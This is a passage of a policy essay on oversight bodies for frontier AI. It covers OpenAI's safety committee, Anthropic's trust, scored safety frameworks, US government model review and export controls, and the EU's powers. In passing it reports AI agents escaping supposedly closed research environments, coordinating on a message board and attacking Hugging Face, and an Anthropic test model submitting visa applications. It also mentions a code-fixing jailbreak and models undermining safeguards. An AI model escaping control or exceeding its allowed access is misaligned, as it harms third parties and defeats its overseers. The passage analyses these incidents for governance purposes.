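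A new Australian law would still depend on a foreign company's cooperation, and a reporting law elsewhere might not help Australians at all. Under the 15-day limit Anthropic has proposed, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by August 27 if the 15 days began when its security team recorded it. But if the law only required developers to tell an agency in their own country, the victim could still be waiting to hear about it. Developers should also have to tell the victim, and to call the national cyber agency if the victim doesn't answer.

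OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, and its agents now use stored copies of web pages. If stored copies are good enough for the research, the company had a reasonable alternative to live access in June, so the training failed the first of van de Poel's conditions. The September escape, in which another agent reached a public chatbot from a supposedly closed environment, is a reason to test such a block before relying on it. Still, an oversight body could have required a block without knowing that Australia was at risk, whereas an advocate or a public consultation would have depended on somebody guessing that first.

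## Committees inside AI companies and their power to stop a project

A committee inside an AI company is usually the first body that could order a precaution such as cutting agents off from the live internet. Whether the company would obey depends on the committee's powers.

A committee inside an AI company needs a binding veto over projects, because managers can ignore an advisory panel. The company has to give the committee information without being asked, since members can't ask about a test they have never heard of. The committee also needs its own staff to read that information, or it will have to rely on summaries from the managers under review. Members should be protected from dismissal by the people they may have to overrule. They should also have a legal duty that excludes profit from safety decisions, so that shareholders can't easily sue them over an expensive delay.

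Even a body with strong legal powers can lose if staff and investors refuse to accept its decisions, as happened at OpenAI in 2023.

### OpenAI's board crisis in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board controlled the company that built the models. The directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission, not to investors. On November 17, they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

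After OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to him and any employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the deal might have collapsed without Altman. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

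OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, but they couldn't make anyone work for his replacement. They also gave almost no explanation, so employees had little reason to take their side. A law firm's review later found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

The crisis is an imperfect guide to what would happen if a committee refused to approve a model. Firing a popular chief executive put everyone's job and shares in doubt, which a two-month delay wouldn't do. A committee could also build support beforehand by imposing short delays and explaining them to staff, so that a long one would not shock them.

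### The agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, soon after several senior safety staff had left. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman would lead the committee and that its job was to make recommendations. Altman stepped down from the committee later that year, and in September 2024 the board gave it authority to oversee the safety of model development and deployment.

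Those powers became harder to remove in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, because they supervise charities in those states. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

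OpenAI promised in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would remain a committee of the nonprofit and have an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The SSC can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This power is valuable when risks are unmeasured, because the committee can refuse a model for reasons that no policy anticipated.

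The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and must receive the same safety information as its directors. When those directors decide safety and security issues, they may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

If OpenAI breaks these promises, California can take it to court in San Francisco. This is unusually strong protection, since most company committees exist only as long as the company wants them. OpenAI must also warn the state before materially changing the SSC's authority, though it doesn't need permission.

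It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run. The memorandum explicitly mentions halting releases, but the approval right covers safety in "model development" and so may extend beyond releases. The contract that defines this right isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the SSC could have stopped the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI has not publicly explained what counts as a safety and security decision. If managers classed a decision as research or product planning, the committee might never see it, and directors could again weigh profit when making it.

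The duty to ignore profit is also weaker than it sounds. A director might sincerely believe that OpenAI can fulfil its mission only by staying ahead of less careful rivals, and that doing so requires a lot of revenue. That director could approve a risky release for largely commercial reasons while thinking only about the mission.

### Directors who sit on both boards

In early September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The nonprofit is supposed to control the company, so the nine directors on both boards were largely supervising themselves.

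According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run Nubank and BNY, banks that are OpenAI customers. A director whose business relies on OpenAI's products isn't independent in the way a medical review board's outside member is supposed to be. Such a director won't always favour a quick release, though, because a bank has a lot to lose from a model that attacks computer networks.

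Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, but Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025 that the nonprofit's right to fire them was "non-exclusive", so others may also be able to remove a director.

The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director serving only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano's appointment on September 9, 2026, met this condition about six weeks before the deadline. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, announced that he would join the SSC and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page, calls this the bare minimum because only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors were not also on the company's board.

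Christiano is still a strong appointment. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. When he joined the board, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, so he was probably not chosen to reassure investors. One drawback is that the government has lost some of his help, because he has kept a post there but will stay out of all its model evaluations.

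Nine directors can still outvote two. The California memorandum named Kolter as the SSC's first chair under the new structure, but it did not require the board to give a reason for replacing him or Christiano. The committee's independence therefore depends partly on directors who must also consider the company's finances.

### Two formal requests for delay

Kolter, who leads OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the SSC could ask the company to delay a model until certain conditions were met. He wouldn't say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*).

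Kolter was more forthcoming in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee's requests for more information before its final review had also caused delays. Kolter said the company had not pushed back.

This is the best public evidence that the SSC does more than approve what the company submits. But Kolter didn't say which models the committee had delayed or what OpenAI changed as a result. Because the company has cooperated, nobody knows what would happen if it resisted, or if the committee wanted to stop a model that OpenAI badly needed to sell.

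A veto can work without anyone using it, because a company that expects a refusal may fix a model before submitting it. The committee's two formal requests in about two years therefore don't prove that it is timid. Outsiders could judge this better if the committee published a short notice after each delay, explaining the reason and the company's response. The committee could publish the notice after the release and leave out anything that would help an attacker.

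### Staffing and the summer's incidents

When OpenAI signed the agreements, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told the Associated Press that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's committee could hire staff. Ten months later, Calvin co-signed Not For Private Gain's report, which found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

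The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to give out grants and run its operations, and it still had no chief executive. The SSC's members are part-time directors. In the Hugging Face incident, agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A director who read one per minute would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 forty-hour weeks, to read them all. The members must therefore rely on a summary, and without staff of their own, they will probably get it from the company.

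The nonprofit could fix a staff shortage at the SSC fairly easily. Under the California memorandum, the company must give the nonprofit any staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. So if the SSC is short of staff, the most likely reason is that the board hasn't asked for enough.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, may not see oversight as the nonprofit's main job. When a lawyer asked him at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". He was right that the nonprofit can leave the research to the company, but it needs people who can check the company's work.

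Not For Private Gain also could not find out whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier escapes before agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee the company's investigation of the incident. This is awkward because the investigation ought to cover what the committee itself knew and when. California's attorney general is conducting a separate investigation, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

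Much of the campaign's criticism is based on a lack of public information, and the SSC may have more help than outsiders can see. OpenAI could clarify this in the annual report it must publish, the first of which was due by late October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked that the report cover the committee's budget and staff, when the committee learned of each incident, and whether its powers would survive a stock market listing. The memorandum requires only an account of progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could comply with a report that mostly described charitable grants.

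### Whether bad news reaches the committee

Kolter's right to see the same papers as the company's directors is useful only if somebody puts the bad news in those papers. Researchers several levels below the board are often the first to see a problem.

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment. They then wrote to the SSC and two other internal bodies. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, during the Hugging Face investigation. The three say they had followed the company's norms at the time, and that OpenAI was still writing its rules on such contacts.

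This is one side of an employment dispute. OpenAI may have had good reasons, and according to the letter, Jasmine Wang had opened a sensitive email meant for an executive, which Wang says was an accident. But even a justified dismissal can frighten other people if they don't know what is allowed. An engineer who sees a colleague lose a job after talking to evaluators may decide not to mention an odd result.

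The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, which it did the following month, though on narrower terms.

An internal committee should have a confidential channel for staff that bypasses their managers. It could also review any proposed dismissal of safety staff before it takes effect. This review would slow some justified dismissals, but only a small number of employees would need the protection.

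### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, gives outsiders power over who runs the company. Its few trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect directors, a power Anthropic phased in from one seat to a majority of the board. The Trust's early choices included Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Paul Christiano was one of the first trustees, before he left to work for the government.

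The Trust can't halt a release or a training run. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous, they could try to persuade the directors or replace some of them, and the new directors could then overrule the chief executive. This would be slow if a test were going wrong over a weekend, and it might provoke a revolt like the one OpenAI's board faced in 2023. The Trust is better suited to changing a company's direction over several years.

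Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether the company's safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust receives reports on the risks. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trustees, who can object to changes but cannot veto them.

The lack of a veto matters because Anthropic has weakened the policy. Earlier versions committed it to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, dropped that firm commitment, partly on the grounds that a company that stopped alone would let less careful rivals move ahead. Outsiders no longer have a clear rule, but version 3 also introduced regular public risk reports, which give them more evidence.

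| | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members? | The nonprofit's board | The existing trustees |
| Can it halt a release? | Yes | No |
| Can it choose the company's directors? | No, the nonprofit's full board does | Yes, a majority of them |
| Can the company's directors weigh profit in safety decisions? | No | Yes, alongside the public benefit |
| Who could weaken it? | The nonprofit's board, within the limits of the agreements | A large enough majority of shareholders |

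The SSC can block a particular model, but the full board can replace the committee's members. Anthropic's trustees are harder for managers to remove, but they can't block anything directly. A company could combine the two designs by letting independent trustees appoint a committee with a veto.

### How twelve companies' frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible for what. For each company and criterion, the paper gives a score, the passage that supports it, and a suggestion for improvement.

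Anthropic had the highest total score, at 34%, and Cohere had the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

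The gap is widest for governance, perhaps because companies can copy it from older industries, whereas parts of AI risk analysis don't exist yet. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, even though a company can appoint one without knowing the probability of a disaster. Only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who check whether a company follows its own rules.

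Most frameworks leave chief executives and other managers wide discretion. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. It is also often unclear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. An internal committee would have trouble enforcing such a policy, because managers could ignore its warnings without breaking any rule.

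The scores measure what companies have written down, which may not reflect how careful they are in practice. Two of the researchers, Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, also helped write the risk management proposal that supplied the criteria, so companies that prefer another approach may object to the scores. The study predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's score might now be different. The low scores for governance are still hard to dismiss, since some of the companies had already adopted better practices.

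### OpenAI's two frameworks

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews each model's test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, then makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

The same executive also appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them, which gives members who want another term a reason not to oppose the executive too much. Company leaders can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". That rule is sensible in an emergency, when waiting for a committee could make things worse. It would be safer if it applied only to decisions to stop something, since an urgent need to release a model is much rarer.

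OpenAI's framework handles unmeasured risks poorly. It sets thresholds only for abilities that meet five criteria, one of which is that the company can measure them. It puts the rest in "research categories", which have no thresholds of their own. In 2025, these included the ability to work towards a harmful goal for a long time without direction and the tendency to undermine safeguards. Both were important in the Hugging Face incident. It is reasonable not to set a numerical threshold for something nobody can measure, but the company could have required a committee review instead.

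OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm the release, judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit the change, but if every developer had the same clause, the least careful company could end up setting the standard for the others.

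Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, a watered-down version of this one.

| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the Critical level | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No such commitment |
| Testing by outsiders | OpenAI will arrange it if it thinks a model warrants it and good testing is available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
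| Safety Advisory Group | Judges whether models cross thresholds and whether safeguards are sufficient | No such responsibility |
| Consequence of a breach | Corrective action that OpenAI chooses | A fine of up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 |

The difference in outside testing is smaller than the critics suggest, because OpenAI had attached many conditions to its earlier promise. The missing commitment to halt development is more serious, because it leaves the strictest promise in the document that OpenAI cannot be fined for violating. The law may have encouraged this, since a company that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less. Even the maximum fine for one violation is less than 1% of what a leading model costs to build.

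On September 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Some work on the model had continued through the August pause. Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development depends on when it had "specified" adequate safeguards, and it was writing that specification at the time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also revising the framework itself.

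OpenAI had promised to review its framework at least once a year, but the version in force in September was 17 months old. It described the company as it was before the reorganisation and didn't mention the SSC's power to halt a release.

### The case for and against internal committees

The best argument for an internal committee is that it can act quickly. When OpenAI stopped using its main research model on July 25, it didn't need to hold a hearing or persuade a court. A government agency would usually have to establish its authority and collect evidence before acting. That delay matters because AI agents can break into another company in a weekend.

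Members of an internal committee can also read unredacted records and question the engineers, whereas METR had to leave much of its best evidence about Anthropic out of its public report. Committee members may understand the evidence better too, particularly if they have built such systems, as Christiano has. A company may also tell its own committee about a half-formed worry that its lawyers would not let it send to a regulator.

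These advantages depend on the committee hearing about a problem in time. In early July, even the leaders handling the incident at OpenAI didn't know about the agents' message board, so a committee that met that week could have acted very quickly and still let the tests continue.

Commercial pressure is the main argument against relying on internal committees. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. After that, halting an important release could reduce the company's value by billions of dollars in a day, and many employees would lose money. The directors who removed Altman faced a similar problem when the company was much smaller.

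A company can also change the people and rules that its committee relies on. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whoever is right, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee should have had a say before a reorganisation affected people whose work it depends on.

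OpenAI could reduce this problem by requiring the SSC's approval for any change that weakens a safety framework. It could also publish the old and new wording together and wait 30 days before the change took effect, except when it was making a rule stricter. The attorneys general would then have time to object. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from one that weakens the framework. OpenAI included a list of changes in its 2025 framework, so this part would take almost no extra work.

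## Government review before release

A company can rewrite its own safety policy or replace the members of its oversight committee, but it has no such control over a government agency. The US government had already tested some frontier models before release, under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2026 it also began to influence when companies released their models and who could use them first. Congress had passed no law for this purpose, so officials relied on voluntary cooperation and, in one case, on export controls.

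### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. By early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the Commerce Department had agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. AI companies were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures.

President Donald Trump shelved a first draft of an executive order on AI security in May, then signed a revised version on June 2. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that the draft would have given the government access to new models 90 days in advance, while the final version cut this to 30.

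*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directs security agencies and the Treasury to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and defends secret government networks, then decides which models are "covered frontier models". The director must consult other officials, including the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, but makes the decision alone.

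A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building a model. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

All of this is optional, so on paper the government can only advise. The order states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. It also doesn't specify what should happen if the government finds something alarming, so a developer could still release the model on day 31 despite the testers' findings.

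The 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. Public release might come months later, and the order gives the government no part in that decision. It is strange to stop before general release, when a flaw can spread furthest.

The benchmark also covers only hacking. A model that could help someone grow a pathogen, or that tended to escape its developer's control, would qualify only if it was also good at breaking into computers. Hacking is a reasonable place to start because testers can measure it fairly well. But the benchmark leaves out the harms that are hardest to measure, where an outside reviewer's judgement would be most useful.

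The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered model or provide new money, and that a major developer could decline to take part. Collecting sensitive details about the best models in government systems also gives hackers a new target. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubts that the administration's openness to AI safeguards can make up for the damage it has done to the agencies that must now carry them out.

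### The Fable and Mythos shutdown

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government cut off access to two models that customers were already using. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter telling it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

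Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) cites the research firm Gartner, which said no government had before blocked an AI model that customers were using.

The order reportedly came after Amazon told the administration about a jailbreak, according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

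Anthropic badly wanted its models back, so its account isn't neutral, and the government published nothing that would let the public check it. Anthropic claimed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same thing. If so, shutting down Fable removed very little danger.

The government also had an earlier chance to object. Anthropic says US officials, AISI and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. They found no jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks, and Anthropic warned at release that narrower jailbreaks would exist.

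A reviewer should have decided before the launch whether narrow jailbreaks were acceptable. If they were, finding one was a poor reason for a recall. If they weren't, the government should have objected then, and to other companies' models as well.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026), and the company began restoring access the next day. The shutdown showed that the government can act within hours when it thinks a model is dangerous. It was also a blunt response to one reported jailbreak, because it cut off legitimate users such as hospitals along with hackers.

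### GPT-5.6 and Gold Eagle

On June 26, while Fable and Mythos were still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On July 8, the administration cleared the model for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

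The 12-day delay was short compared with the time it takes to train a frontier model. A staged release is also a sensible way to handle a new hacking ability, because it gives defenders a head start. The objection is mostly to the process, because nobody outside the discussions knows what the government was worried about or what satisfied it.

In mid-July, the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where government and industry find and fix software flaws together. The executive order had called for such a clearinghouse, but a source told CNBC that Gold Eagle would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models early (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen their own early-access partners.

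A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". This accurately describes the order, but it is harder to believe about June, when a company changed its plan for an open launch at the government's request, two weeks after its main rival lost two products.

### The unpublished framework

On August 4, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies met officials at the White House to discuss the voluntary framework the order had called for. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. Their objection is reasonable, because a start-up can't design a model to meet rules that only its larger competitors have discussed with the government.

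The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the framework as covering certain models whose developers don't release their code to the public. If so, it excludes models with published weights, which nobody can recall.

On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite reaching an agreement with a nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the records total 60 pages. They include a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", which the government withheld under three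 exemptions, including one for classified information and one for internal deliberations.

Some secrecy is reasonable. If developers knew the exact hacking tests, they could train their models to do well or badly on them, and a list of what the government can't detect would help its enemies. But it is hard to see why the whole seven-page framework must be secret when the companies it covers have to know what is in it. The government could publish the steps, the deadlines and the names of the officials who decide, and keep the test questions classified.

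Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that nobody knows whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, it could do serious damage, because AISI has run some of the most informative tests of frontier models, and delaying its access would leave everyone with less evidence about them.

### The American system as an oversight body

The government reviewed models under the executive order and used export controls against Anthropic. These actions differ in most of the ways that matter to an oversight body.

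| | Executive Order 14409 | The June 12 export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The NSA director decides which models qualify, but nobody can refuse a release | The Commerce Department |
| By what standard? | A classified test of hacking ability | None made public |
| On what evidence? | The government's own tests | Reportedly, another company's report of a jailbreak |
| How long can it take? | Up to 30 days | No limit made public |
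| Does the company get reasons? | The order doesn't require any | No specific details, according to Anthropic |
| Can the company appeal? | The order creates no enforceable rights | Only in very limited ways |

The best feature of the order is its 30-day time limit, which companies can plan around and which allows a good deal of automated testing. Thirty days is too short for a study like the eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices, so the government would need to begin slower studies while the model was still in training.

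The decision-makers are all government officials, and most work on security. They can read classified intelligence about who might misuse a model, which no company committee can do. However, none of them is responsible for representing third parties that the model might harm, such as small firms or foreign hospitals.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because part of its work is breaking into foreign computer systems. It might want a powerful hacking model for itself and want to delay other people's access, for reasons that have little to do with public safety. Requiring the civilian cybersecurity agency to agree to each decision would partly address this conflict.

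The lack of reasons is probably the worst defect. A company that doesn't know why the government objected can't fix the problem, and other companies can't avoid repeating it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the Commerce Department could explain what kind of threat it was addressing, what would remove it, and whether other models were likely to have the same weakness. None of this would require publishing the jailbreak.

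### Licensing without a law

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government has created a de facto licensing system. Officials now influence what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the company can release it to the public. None of these steps amounts to licensing by itself, but a company that has seen a rival lose its products will treat the government's requests as mandatory.

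Conner worries more about favouritism. Because the rules are secret, a president could let one political party use a powerful model before an election and keep it from the other, or hold back a company while approving a competitor in which his family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, and Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

Some evidence makes the worry plausible. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic since February and had labelled it a supply chain risk. On August 28, a federal judge ruled that the government's attempts to punish the company were unlawful, calling them "illegal and baseless" (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). That case was separate from the export controls, so it doesn't prove that they were also retaliation. But an oversight body needs people to believe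 that it would treat companies alike, and the ruling gives them reason to doubt that this government would.

Heath (2026) objects in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order rests on broad executive discretion and avoids both ordinary rulemaking and the courts. With public notice and comment, smaller companies would probably have raised some of their complaints before the framework took effect.

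Even people who dislike regulation can find vague rules worse than strict ones. By late June, some in the industry longed for a return to regulation like that under the previous president, Joe Biden, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

### Speed, secrecy and competition with China

The best argument for the American system is that it was in place when officials needed it. Trump signed the order about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and Congress rarely passes a major law that quickly. If a model can already find serious flaws in hospital and bank software, an imperfect review in June may be more useful than a good one two years later.

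Officials also have to deal with threats they can't discuss in public. If they learned from a spy that a foreign agency was about to use a particular jailbreak, explaining their decision could expose the source. This is a good reason to keep some evidence secret, but it doesn't explain why the framework itself has to be secret.

When cooperation is voluntary, companies may show more to officials who are helping them than they would to officials who might fine them, and engineers can discuss a half-finished test without a lawyer in the room. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). But the export controls weakened this advantage, because a company that expects a jailbreak report to lead to a shutdown has a reason not to report jailbreaks.

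Competition with China is an argument for keeping any review short. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which CNBC said had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, responded, "This is how you lose the AI race."

A fixed delay does less harm than this suggests. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis estimated in January that China was about six months behind. If review delayed every American release by 30 days, the delays wouldn't add up, because companies could keep building the next model during the review. Their own research would barely slow down, and the lead in public releases would fall once, from about six months to five.

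If the gap between American and Chinese models is close to zero, as it appeared to be from Kimi K3, a month's delay matters more. The review also achieves less, because anyone who wants the ability can get it from a Chinese model that the US government never reviews. Officials should therefore check whether a comparable model is already available before they hold back a new one. By Anthropic's account, they didn't do this with Fable.

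Unpredictable shutdowns create a different problem by giving customers a reason to seek alternatives. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models, especially those with published weights, would be an attractive backup for some uses. A foreign bank might accept a 30-day wait for a new model, but it would hesitate to depend on one that could be shut off without warning.

### The September accord

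On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that each company should have.

| Layer | Its job |
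|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevent unintended hacking |
| An internal checking team | Test whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems |
| An outside auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently |
| An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company fixes the problems |

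Unlike the June order, the accord covers training as well as release, and the risks it lists include biological and chemical threats. If OpenAI had properly followed an accord like this, it would have had someone checking whether the controls on its hacking tests worked before agents reached Hugging Face.

The board committee's main power is to receive reports, and it has no stated right to stop a model. The accord also leaves open whether a company can choose its own outside auditor.

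The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A public promise can still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives its customers. A company that advertised all four layers but had only two would risk a lawsuit, though one that quietly did the minimum under each heading probably wouldn't.

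### The Super Intelligence Force

A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force is supposed to make the accord more definite. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and leads it with three other officials. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which began a 120-day term. The term ends on February 12, 2027.

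Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the defence department, is building a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks, and "model control and accountability". The last subject is welcome because the government's benchmark doesn't test for loss of control.

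*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility, but they didn't set a reporting deadline or a penalty for missing it.

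In November, the Justice Department created its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force. This could give the warnings some weight, because prosecutors can use existing laws. But an oversight body is supposed to act before the damage, not after somebody has broken the law, as prosecutors do.

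By early December, the Super Intelligence Force had been working for about 50 days and no recommendations had become public. It can't approve or refuse a model, so for now it is better described as a group that might design an oversight body.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission has legal powers that the American system lacks, but they mostly apply after release. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to put a model on the market. They must notify the Commission within two weeks once training passes the AI Act's compute threshold, or once they know that it will. They must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also apply these duties to a smaller model if it judges the model similarly capable.

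Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents from the company. If those aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk to the EU, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the Commission an alert.

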